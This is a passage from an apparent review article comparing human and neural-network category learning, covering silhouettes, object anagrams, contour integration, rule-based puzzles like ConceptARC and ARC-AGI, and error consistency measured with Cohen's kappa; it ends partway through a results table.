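The first experiment used 40 silhouettes filled with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The first choice of the network VGG-19 matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture for 4. On average, the correct shape was its 209th choice out of 1,000, although people in pilot studies readily named all the shapes. The network used shape more for manufactured objects than for animals. It gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

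A network that fails on such pictures may still have information about shape but give other features more weight. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, and to address it they also used pictures with little or no surface information. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but they classified some black silhouettes correctly. The last experiment tested whether the networks had used overall form or local contours to do this.

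Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes either by disrupting the overall form while keeping the local features, or by changing the local contours while keeping the overall form. According to *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, they changed the contours by adding tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly.

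| Silhouette | Overall form | Local contours | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted form | Lost | Mostly kept | 28% correct | Same answers as for the ordinary silhouettes |
| Serrated edge | Kept | Changed | No difficulty | Below chance |

People failed to recognise silhouettes whose overall shape had been disrupted but succeeded when only the local contour had been changed, as expected of learners that depend on the whole. The networks did the opposite, so they had probably recognised the original silhouettes by short stretches of contour. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks have some access to local shape and none to global shape.

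The correct answer was still the original animal or object, so people's low score of 28% reflects their sensitivity to the change. The networks scored better because the change did not affect their answers.

People also don't need the overall form when a picture contains enough other information. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, people lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when photographs were shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, presumably because they could still see fur, eyes or wheels. A silhouette has none of these, so the result for disrupted silhouettes shows what people do when they have only an outline.

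The serrations are weaker evidence than the disrupted silhouettes. They add a fine pattern that was absent from the networks' training images, which might interfere with a network that does have some information about overall form. The disrupted silhouettes mostly avoid this problem because they keep the familiar local contours. But "no access" to overall form is a strong conclusion to draw from two networks trained on the same photographs and labels.

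### Animals with the lower half reversed

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, disrupted animal silhouettes in a simpler way. They cut each silhouette along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. The result is still a single figure, and nearly all of its outline comes from a real animal, but the legs may now face away from the head. In another version, they left the two halves as separate pieces next to each other.

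*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments adapted for networks, summarises the results. People did much worse with both altered versions. The networks did about as well with the flipped silhouettes as with the originals, and training meant to make them attend to the whole did not change this. Even networks trained to have a shape bias relied more on local features. The experiment confirmed the earlier result with a better-controlled change to the images, and showed that a network can have more shape bias without making more use of configural shape.

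Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical figure does not change it, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. Both weaknesses would make a learner look less sensitive to overall form than it is, but neither explains why people and networks responded so differently to the same figures.

It is also possible to compare overall form and local detail without deciding what counts as a part. If t runs from 0 to 1 once around an outline, and the complex number z(t) gives the position of each point, then the outline is a sum of waves:

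z(t) = Σ_k c_k e^(2πikt).

The low-frequency waves, with k close to zero, give the broad form, such as whether the figure is long or round. Those with k far from zero give small bumps and corners, so serrations mostly change these and leave the broad form alone. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) describe people as much more sensitive than ImageNet-trained networks to the low frequencies. This agrees with the results for serrated edges, and it means that people and networks differ in degree, since a network can be somewhat sensitive to the broad form and still give most weight to the bumps.

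### Cats made of crosses

The experiments of 2018 and 2022 did not show whether newer networks have the same weakness. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues reported in the journal *iScience* that they had compared people with more than 200 networks of widely varying design and training. The dpa-AFX news article *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes their experiments.

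Kato and He's team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images showed only a black silhouette, which kept the overall form but removed everything inside it. Others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind showed many small copies of objects filling the picture, which kept their inner details but destroyed the usual outline. These images are similar to the single-feature items in the experiments with coloured figures.

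No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions. Whenever the silhouette was the only guide, the networks did worse than people.

A further experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with many small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks failed completely, classifying cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chainmail or roundworms.

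These answers are less absurd than they sound, because all four are ImageNet classes and a field of small crosses does look something like chainmail. The 1,000 classes available to the network include one that suits the crosses as well as one that suits the outline. With only 48 everyday categories to choose from, some of the same networks might have answered "cat". The experiment therefore tests cue conflict as well as silhouette recognition, so the plain black silhouettes are better evidence that the networks had trouble with the outline itself.

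Models trained on both images and text came much closer to people's accuracy overall than ordinary image networks did, but they lost this advantage when the overall form was disturbed or was the only cue, as in a silhouette. In the suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP lost about as little accuracy as people when a 3 × 3 shuffle broke up the outline. This doesn't contradict the first finding, because it shows only that CLIP can often recognize objects without the outline, not that it can recognize them from the outline alone.

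### Two animals from the same sixteen tiles

A disrupted silhouette no longer clearly belongs to any category. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem by making "object anagrams", pictures whose pieces can be rearranged to form a different recognisable object. In one pair, the same 16 square tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They made them with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. For the wolf and the elephant, the program estimated at each step which noise to remove to make the picture more like a wolf. It then put the tiles in their second order and estimated which noise to remove to make that picture more like an elephant. It returned the second estimate to the first order and added the two:

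ε = ε_wolf + Π⁻¹(ε_elephant),

where Π is the rearrangement of the tiles and Π⁻¹ reverses it. By the last step, the picture suited both descriptions. Every picture imitated black paint on a grey background, so neither colour nor style gave the category away.

There were nine categories. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ [both pictures in the pair correct],

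where N is the number of pairs and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network that guesses among nine categories gets both right in 1 of 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

The most important part of the method is that it requires correct answers for both pictures in a pair. A network that uses only which tiles are present, and ignores their order, will give the same answer to both, so it could be right on half of all the pictures and still score 0. A network also can't raise its score merely by relying less on texture, as it can with shape bias.

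The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly the human level. Versions of three vision transformers scored highest: DINOv2, which learned from photographs alone, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions. The table gives the results for three networks.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Photographs with category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
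| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Photographs alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The first two are both B/16 vision transformers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet one scores more than three times as high as the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. Letting every patch exchange information with every other patch isn't enough to produce this ability, because the lower-scoring supervised ViT does that too.

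Doshi and colleagues also tested three ways to raise shape bias: training a network on stylised photographs, training it on images altered to mislead it, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their activity. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. The result fits Baker and Elder's finding and makes it less likely that a network will learn overall form just because training discourages it from using texture.

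The scores are less precise than the decimal places make them look, because each is based on only 72 ordered pairs of different categories from a set of nine. The three scores in the table correspond to 17, 56 and 44 correct pairs. Chance could move a score of 61% by about ten percentage points in either direction. SigLIP's lead over the supervised ViT is far too large to be chance, but its lead over DINOv2 might not hold with another set of anagrams.

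The style of the pictures may also have helped some networks. Captioned pictures from the web include many paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet could fail on a painted wolf because of the paint rather than the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with high scores also did better in other tests, including recognition in noisy images and reliance on the object over its background. The score is therefore less likely to measure only familiarity with paintings, though broader training alone might improve results in all these tests.

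A network could also have found the answer without using the overall form, by recognising the new local patterns that strokes form where two tiles meet. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, convolutional networks that classify an image from small areas and never combine those areas into a larger arrangement. These areas included the seams between tiles, but the BagNets scored close to chance.

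### How DINOv2 combines distant patches

The high scores show that some networks use the arrangement, and experiments on the internal workings of DINOv2 suggest how. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. In each layer, or block, a process called attention lets every patch take in information from the others. An additional element, the class token, gathers information from the whole image, and researchers use it as the network's summary of that image.

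Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one part of the network at a time. In the "attend inside" condition, a patch could take in information only from patches one or two steps away, and in the "attend outside" condition, only from patches farther away. The class token could still use every patch. They then measured how much the class token had changed and how many anagram pairs the network still classified correctly.

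When the network could use only nearby patches, the token changed considerably and the score fell sharply. The effect was largest in the middle blocks and smaller near the beginning and end. When the network could use only distant patches, almost nothing changed. Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchanges between patches more than two patches apart are both necessary and sufficient for the network's summary and its score.

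However, the two restrictions leave very different numbers of patches available. "Attend inside" leaves each patch at most 13 of the 256, itself and the 12 within two steps, while "attend outside" leaves at least 243. The first restriction might hurt performance more simply because it removes about 95% of the patches, regardless of their distance. A fairer control would leave each patch with 12 others chosen at random from the entire image. If distance matters, the network should do better with these than with the 12 nearby ones.

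The difference between blocks is stronger evidence, because the same restriction did much more harm in the middle of the network than at either end. Doshi and colleagues also compared the network's internal responses to different pictures. The responses reflected a picture's local content in the early blocks and its overall arrangement in later ones, and the change came at about the depth where the restriction did the most harm. How a network made this change helped predict its Configural Shape Score.

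Letting patches exchange information only with their neighbours did less harm in the supervised ViT from the table than in DINOv2, which suggests that the supervised network made less use of distant patches. Its score had less room to fall, but that doesn't explain the smaller change in its class token. Both networks could exchange information between distant patches, and training seems to have determined how much they did so.

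### Joining fragments into a contour

A learner has to find an object's outline before it can use it. This is harder when parts are missing, but people are good at joining the remaining pieces, a process psychologists call contour integration. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels. The first pictures were fragmented black-and-white versions of the objects.

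People can recognise objects in fragmented pictures well above chance even with very few fragments, and their accuracy becomes nearly perfect as the number of fragments increases. In an early version of the experiment, leading networks did no better than guessing at any level of fragmentation.

Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, used two kinds of fragments to find out what people gain from joining them. One kind consisted of short line segments that run in the direction of the contour. The other consisted of dots, which show where the contour passes but not its direction. The integration bias is

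accuracy with segments − accuracy with dots.

A learner that links each fragment to the next should do better with segments, because a segment's direction shows where the next fragment is likely to be. People had this bias towards segments. Networks varied, and those trained on more images had a larger bias and recognised the objects better.

Part of the correlation between integration bias and accuracy would appear even if integration didn't help. A network that guesses on both kinds of picture has near-chance accuracy and near-zero bias, so a group that includes many such networks will show a correlation. The training experiment in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* is better evidence because it changed the networks directly. Networks trained to join fragments acquired the integration bias and also had a higher shape bias than networks trained specifically to prefer shape.

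Convolutional and other networks can therefore learn to join fragments, either through special training or, it appears, from a very large number of ordinary pictures, so the ability is not unique to biological vision. Joining fragments is still only part of seeing a whole. A network could trace the outline of Baker and Elder's flipped animals perfectly and still not respond to the legs facing the wrong way.

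### How general the difference is

The 2018 claim that networks have no access to global shape was reasonable for AlexNet and VGG-19, but it is no longer true of networks in general. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify both pictures in most of the anagram pairs, which they could not do without such access. On this task, the difference between people and networks depends largely on training, since two transformers of the same type scored 24% and 78%.

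It is less clear which part of the training matters. SigLIP learned from captions and the supervised ViT from labels, but their training pictures also differed in number and variety. DINOv2 shows that captions are not necessary. Learning without labels doesn't seem to be enough, because other networks in the comparison, including BEiT and the masked autoencoders, also learned largely without labels, and Doshi and colleagues don't name them among the best. More data improved contour integration, so it may have helped with the anagrams too.

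For silhouettes, the difference has so far been more general. Given only the outline, all the networks tested by Kato and He's team did worse than people, including those trained with text, and the five networks tested by Cutler and colleagues did much worse. Networks can still reach human accuracy on some other tests of form. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* that networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene did so for three-dimensional shape.

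The results for anagrams and silhouettes can both be right because the pictures contain different information. An anagram of an elephant has strokes inside its outline that suggest an eye, a trunk and legs, and a network can use the arrangement of these parts. A silhouette has only the border between black and white. A network trained on photographs has rarely had to rely on that border alone, so it may have learned how inner parts are arranged without learning to recognise many objects by their outlines.

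The two comparisons also set different standards. A high score on anagrams requires only that a network get the answers right, while Kato and He's team asked whether a network reproduced the human pattern in every condition. Some people might fail this stricter test too. In the experiments with coloured figures, some participants used shape and others colour, so one person's pattern would have predicted another's badly. The best standard for a network is therefore how closely people's patterns match each other, because no network can be expected to match people more closely than that.

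## Abstract rules and surface patterns

The arrangement of an object's parts is a relation that a learner can see in a single picture. Other categories depend on relations or rules shared by items that look quite different. The "blickets" described earlier, for example, were pairs of shapes that matched in form or colour, so no particular form or colour made a pair a blicket. A learner can still classify such items correctly by using a surface pattern, which is a regularity in the examples' particular colours, numbers, positions or words that doesn't involve the relation itself.

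Suppose a puzzle shows rows of three coloured squares, and the solver has to name the colour in the middle. Computers usually receive the colours as code numbers, so one row might be 3, 5, 8, with the answer 5. That answer fits two rules, because 5 is the middle number both by position and by size. If the numbers are different and in random order, the two rules agree on one row in three, and on all of three example rows one time in 27. If a solver considers 100 wrong rules that each have a 1 in 27 chance of fitting all the examples, nearly four of them will fit on average. The row 5, 3, 8 would distinguish the two rules, because the answer is 3 by position and 5 by size.

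*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a program that solves puzzles by searching for combinations of explicit rules. Of the solutions that fitted the examples, those with at most one rule almost always solved the test item too, but only 47% of those with four or more rules did. Longer solutions may be more likely to fit the examples by accident because there are far more of them, but harder puzzles may also need longer solutions.

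### Boards with the same statistics but no rule

In 2023, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues tried to separate a rule from the statistical patterns it produces (*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*). Players saw a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing. Each click uncovered a red or a blue tile, and players had to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a symmetrical pattern, a pyramid, or two copies of the same shape.

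For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made boards with similar statistics that no rule had generated. They called these metamers, after the term for lights that differ physically but look the same colour. They first trained a small network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48, which it usually did with at least 95% accuracy. Then they filled a grid at random, hid one tile and coloured it red with the probability

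P(tile is red | the other 48 tiles),

as estimated by the network. They did this for every tile and went over the whole grid 20 times. The finished boards closely matched the rule boards in the number of red tiles and in how often neighbouring tiles, in twos and threes, had the same colour. Only the pyramid and symmetry boards differed significantly from their metamers on some of these measures.

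Eight hundred people played without any training, 50 for each rule and 50 for each set of metamers. The networks trained on one kind of board for at least two million games before they played new boards of that kind. A player's score was

z = (b − m) / s,

where b is the number of blue tiles uncovered, and m and s are the average and standard deviation for a simple program that clicks at random next to known red tiles. A lower score is better.

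People did better on the rule boards, and all four types of network did better on the metamers. The t value in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. Because t grows with the number of players, the last column gives the difference in standard deviations. This conversion assumes that equal numbers of networks played each kind of board.

| Player | Did better on | t | Difference in standard deviations |
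|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rule boards | 13.8 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network | Metamers | 4.9 | 0.63 |
| Recurrent network with extra memory | Metamers | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| Transformer | Metamers | 8.9 | 1.15 |
| CoRelNet, which compares tiles with one another | Metamers | 3.5 | 0.45 |

People clearly did better than the recurrent network on the rule boards. The network did better than people on the metamers for seven of the eight rules, but its average lead over all eight was not significant. There were also exceptions within each group. People did no better with symmetry than with its metamers, and the network did better with rectangles and crosses than with their metamers.

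Individual choices show more directly what a player uses. On one half-finished symmetry board, the network tended to click a tile that the rule guaranteed to be blue, while most of the ten people tested clicked one guaranteed to be red. Kumar and colleagues chose boards like this from the rules with the largest differences between people and the network, so these examples show what the difference looks like better than they show how common it is.

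As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a neural network made the metamers, so they may contain exactly the regularities that networks learn easily. They also trained a network on all eight rules and no metamers. For seven of the rules, it still did at least as well on the metamers as on new rule boards, so whatever it had learned was evidently also present in boards without the rule. This is good evidence about these networks, but people had known about rectangles and pyramids for years before they played, so the experiment can't show whether people and networks would differ if they had the same experience.

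### Rules in the solver's own words

Solvers can also describe the rule they think they are using. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) but is simpler. François Chollet published ARC in 2019, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1.

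In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the finished grid and the rule. The models received the grids either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw images.

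The researchers graded a rule as correct and intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, as correct but unintended if it worked on the examples for some other reason, and as incorrect if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule was correct but unintended because it fit the examples, although it gave the wrong grid on the test. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which was incorrect because it did not fit all the examples.

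The table shows the grades for puzzles with a correct grid when the models could also write and run Python code. The last column gives the share of all 480 puzzles, solved or not, for which the solver stated the intended rule.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not graded | Intended, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% | 57.3% |
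| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% | Unknown |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 solved slightly more of them than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this gap is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to grade. People had the intended rule for 91% of their correct grids if those rules were like the others, but if none of them were intended, the figure falls to 74%, hardly more than o3's. The earlier study also collected no rules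 from people who gave a wrong grid.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the models had found the intended rule. When the puzzles were given as text, o3's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than Claude's, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. When the puzzles were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, because they often misread the size of the grid or misplaced an object.

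People saw colours rather than numbers, so they could not sort shapes by colour number. Nobody has tested whether people would use such patterns if they received the puzzles as text. The format doesn't seem to fully explain o3's unintended rules, because o3 gave nearly as many with images as with text. However, its Python tools may have let it turn the images back into numbers.

### The bottom shape in a stack

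One ConceptARC puzzle shows overlapping shapes, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude's rule was to choose the colour with the lowest density, where

density = visible cells / cells in the smallest rectangle around them.

This can work because covering part of a shape lowers its density, as long as the rectangle around the visible part stays the same. For example, suppose a solid blue 3 × 3 square covers the centre of a red 5 × 5 square, hiding 9 of the 25 red cells. The density of red is then 16/25, or 0.64, while the density of blue is 9/9, or 1, so the rule correctly chooses red.

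If a blue plus sign made of five cells replaces the blue square, the blue density is 5/9, or about 0.56, while the red square, with 20 cells visible, has a density of 0.80. The rule then gives the wrong answer, the plus sign, which is on top. The rule also fails if a solid blue rectangle covers the two right-hand columns of the red square, because the visible red cells form a full 3 × 5 rectangle and both colours have a density of 1.

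Density is a proxy for being at the bottom, because in the examples it accompanies the right answer but doesn't define it. Claude's rule worked on all the examples, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so no score on this puzzle could have revealed that Claude was using density. Puzzles about stacks produced the most rules of this type. When these puzzles were presented as text, about 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across the 16 concepts.

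### Whether solvers use the rules they state

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, because a model might produce a grid in one way and then write a rule that merely describes the result. The rule and grid matched in 92% to 98% of cases with text and 94% to 97% with images, so it's unlikely that many of the rules were made up carelessly. But if the density rule and the intended rule lead to the same grid, the check can't show which one the model used.

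Wrong grids are more informative about whether o3 used the rules it stated. With text, o3 gave 117 wrong grids, and for 61 of them it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Its rules matched its grids in 98% of all text cases, so most of those 61 grids must be what the stated rule would produce. A solver can go wrong in many ways, so o3 is unlikely to have produced these matching grids without following the rule.

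The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried the same 48 puzzles three times, its rule got the same grade every time on only 54% to 56% of them. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally solves that puzzle. People's accounts of their own reasoning are also imperfect, although often intuitive and coherent, according to *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026).

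A better test changes the feature and measures the effect, as the suppression tests did for photographs. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten colour numbers with symbols such as @ and #. The symbols still show which cells share a colour, but they lack the numerical order that some of the unintended rules relied on. They gave both versions of the public ARC puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In two attempts at ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%.

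A solver that used only the relations among the cells should have done as well with symbols as with numbers. Beger and colleagues, who describe the experiment as preliminary, infer that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the usual number format. It may have used patterns in the numbers, or the symbols may have been harder for it to process simply because they were unfamiliar.

### Rules reconstructed from wrong answers

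LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, searched for programs that reproduce the mistakes people and models make on ARC-AGI-1. They started with a short program that carried out the correct rule and asked a language model to propose small edits that might explain a particular wrong grid. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced exactly that grid. This method accounted for 49% of the human errors they analysed, from a dataset of more than 1,700 people, and 51% to 63% of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort.

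In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so these people probably settled on it without checking it against every example. Programs that fitted only some of the examples accounted for about 21% of the reconstructed human errors. On one half of the puzzles, 41% of these programs fitted the first example or examples on the screen, and only 17% fitted the last. We would expect this pattern if people check a rule against the examples in order and stop early.

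The most common mistake was to apply the right operation to the wrong attribute, such as position instead of rarity. This accounted for 45% of the reconstructed human errors and 43% to 64% of the models' errors, though the models' figures come from a smaller set of puzzles. For both people and models, the reconstructed rules also tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

Some differences remained. The models' programs contained extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people, who more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to use such details to tell human errors from model errors. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, this fell to between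 57% and 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Rules that fit every example but fail the test were much rarer here than in the ConceptARC results. They made up 1.7% of the reconstructed errors for people and 6.7% for Qwen, whereas o3 stated such rules for 52% of its wrong grids with text. The models and puzzles were different, but the method probably contributed to the gap too. Because the method starts from the correct program and changes a few lines, it is unlikely to find a rule as different from the correct one as sorting shapes by their colour numbers. It also found a median of two different programs for each human error it explained, so a reconstructed rule may not be the one the solver used.

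### Rising puzzle scores

ARC-AGI-2 includes puzzles in which several rules interact, and others that require the solver to work out a symbol's meaning from the puzzle itself. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Neither figure shows which rules the models used. In March 2026, when models still scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributed the drop to fundamental limitations in compositional reasoning, the ability to combine several rules. The later score makes that conclusion look premature. But a score of 95% doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra uses the intended rules, since o3 had already solved ConceptARC puzzles with unintended ones. Beger and colleagues and LeGris and colleagues tested models other than GPT-6 Astra.

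Puzzle designers can make scores more informative by choosing examples that rule out competing rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calls a puzzle "identifiable" if someone has checked that its examples rule out a set of competing rules. It found no report of such a check for two earlier programs that generate ARC puzzles, re-arc and NVARC. The check covers only the rules that the puzzle's designer thought of.

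### Learning a ranking one sentence at a time

A puzzle shows all its examples at once. In a study from 2025, Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, presented a relation piece by piece instead. Five famous Americans had an invented ranking at chess, for example

Lincoln > Einstein > Roosevelt > Presley > Kennedy.

In training, learners judged eight statements true or false. Each statement compared two neighbours in a ranking of people, always with the two names in the same order. A learner could memorise the answers to these statements as strings of words or work out the ranking behind them. Both methods give perfect scores in training but different results on new statements, which reverse the two names or compare people further apart in the ranking.

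Of 72 people, 54 learned the original statements well enough to continue. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three language models, each with about 70 billion connections, by training them further on the same statements. One version of the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other reversed them.

| Learner | All test statements, Einstein higher | All test statements, Presley higher |
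|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

The fine-tuned models were perfectly accurate on the trained statements but at chance when the names were reversed, as when a model had learned whether "Lincoln is better than Einstein" was true and was then tested on "Einstein is better than Lincoln". The models did best on new statements comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom. Han and McClelland suspect that the two ends are easier to learn because, for example, the top-ranked person is the better one in every comparison.

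With the training statements in their prompt, the models learned faster than people and scored higher on the test than after fine-tuning, but they still scored lower than people. Their performance also still depended on whether the ranking matched expectations. Their difficulty seems to have been forming the ranking, because Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly when given the whole ranking.

Some people did not form a full ranking either. In a questionnaire, 37 of the 54 reported that they had the full ranking in mind during the test, and the other 17 relied on it less. The first group was about ten percentage points more accurate and answered faster. These are self-reports made after the test, but the response times support them. The first group took about as long on new statements as on familiar ones, while the others slowed down on reversed statements and on some of the longer comparisons.

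The comparison leaves out the quarter of participants who did not learn the original statements, so the human averages cover only successful learners. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were not trained to reason at length as o3 does, so newer models might form the ranking without help.

### How language models learn what airplanes are like

Everyday category knowledge is also more than a list of word pairs. People know that airplanes are fast, that this includes red airplanes, and that it doesn't apply to broken ones. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested how well language models make such adjustments and how this depends on the text they learn from. They used 199 pairs of a category and a typical property, and measured how strongly a model expects the property with

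G = log p(property) − log p(most likely next word),

which is 0 if the property is the model's first choice and negative otherwise. They tested ten sizes of a model called Pythia and two of OLMo 3, whose training texts are public.

| Expected order of G, with "fast" for airplanes as the example | Share of the 199 pairs in this order |
|---|---|
| "Airplanes are" at least about as high as "Red airplanes are" | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
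| "Airplanes with strong engines are" above "Airplanes are" | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| "Red airplanes are" above "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45% to 58% |
| "Airplanes with broken engines are" above "Slow airplanes are" | 10% to 24% |

Larger models were better at keeping the basic association when the added detail was irrelevant, but not at adjusting it when the detail mattered. The results in the last row are well below the 50% expected by chance. For most of the 199 pairs, each model gave the property a higher probability after a word that contradicts the property (the equivalent of "slow" for airplanes) than after a detail that only makes it less likely (the equivalent of broken engines). One possible reason is a surface pattern in text, where opposites such as "slow" and "fast" often occur near each other.

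Mun and colleagues did not give this test to people. The expected order reasonably describes what is true of airplanes, but a person asked to complete "Airplanes with strong engines are" might well prefer "powerful" to "fast". The second row is therefore weaker evidence of a difference from people than the last row is.

In the public training texts, how a property appeared correlated only weakly with how well models learned it (about 0.2 at most). For a more controlled test, Mun and colleagues trained small models from scratch on children's stories with added sentences about two invented categories: "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. A model that saw only plain statements of the association kept the association in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but a strengthening context raised its expectation of the property in only 3% of comparisons. For a model that saw only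 sentences in which the context mattered, these figures were 35% and 62%.

A mixture of all the sentence types gave the best overall result, with 51% of comparisons in the expected order, against 47% for plain statements alone. This gain is small, and the experiment used only two categories and one size of model. The contrast between 3% and 62% is much larger. It shows that what a model learns about a category can depend on how its training text expresses an association, even when the association stays the same.

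## Comparing the mistakes item by item

Most of the experiments so far used items that researchers designed to separate one feature from another. Researchers can also compare learners without deciding beforehand which features matter, by giving a person and a network the same items and recording which ones each gets wrong. If both used the same features in the same way, they should get the same items wrong.

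### Shared errors and chance

Equal accuracy doesn't show whether two learners make the same mistakes. If each classifies 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong, they may have missed the same 100 pictures or have no errors in common. Counting agreement as both being right or both being wrong, they could agree on anything from 800 to all 1,000 pictures. High agreement therefore means little by itself, since two learners with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of the items.

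Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to correct for this. It applies a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two learners with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach if their errors were independent:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A κ of 1 means the learners err on exactly the same items, a κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means they overlap less than expected by chance.

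If two learners are each 90% accurate, their expected agreement by chance is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If they actually agree on 85% of the items, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. This increase of three percentage points in agreement means that both are wrong on 2.5% of the items, two and a half times the 1% expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to interpret κ. If one learner copied some of the other's answers and decided the rest independently, and the two were equally accurate, κ would be the proportion of answers copied. In this example, that proportion is one in six.

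A high κ doesn't prove that two learners work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two computer programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. A low κ is better evidence that the learners work differently, if nothing else has lowered it.

### The results from 2020 and 2021

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to existing data, including ten people's answers to the 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. The table gives average values for these images. CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to resemble the primate visual system.

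| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
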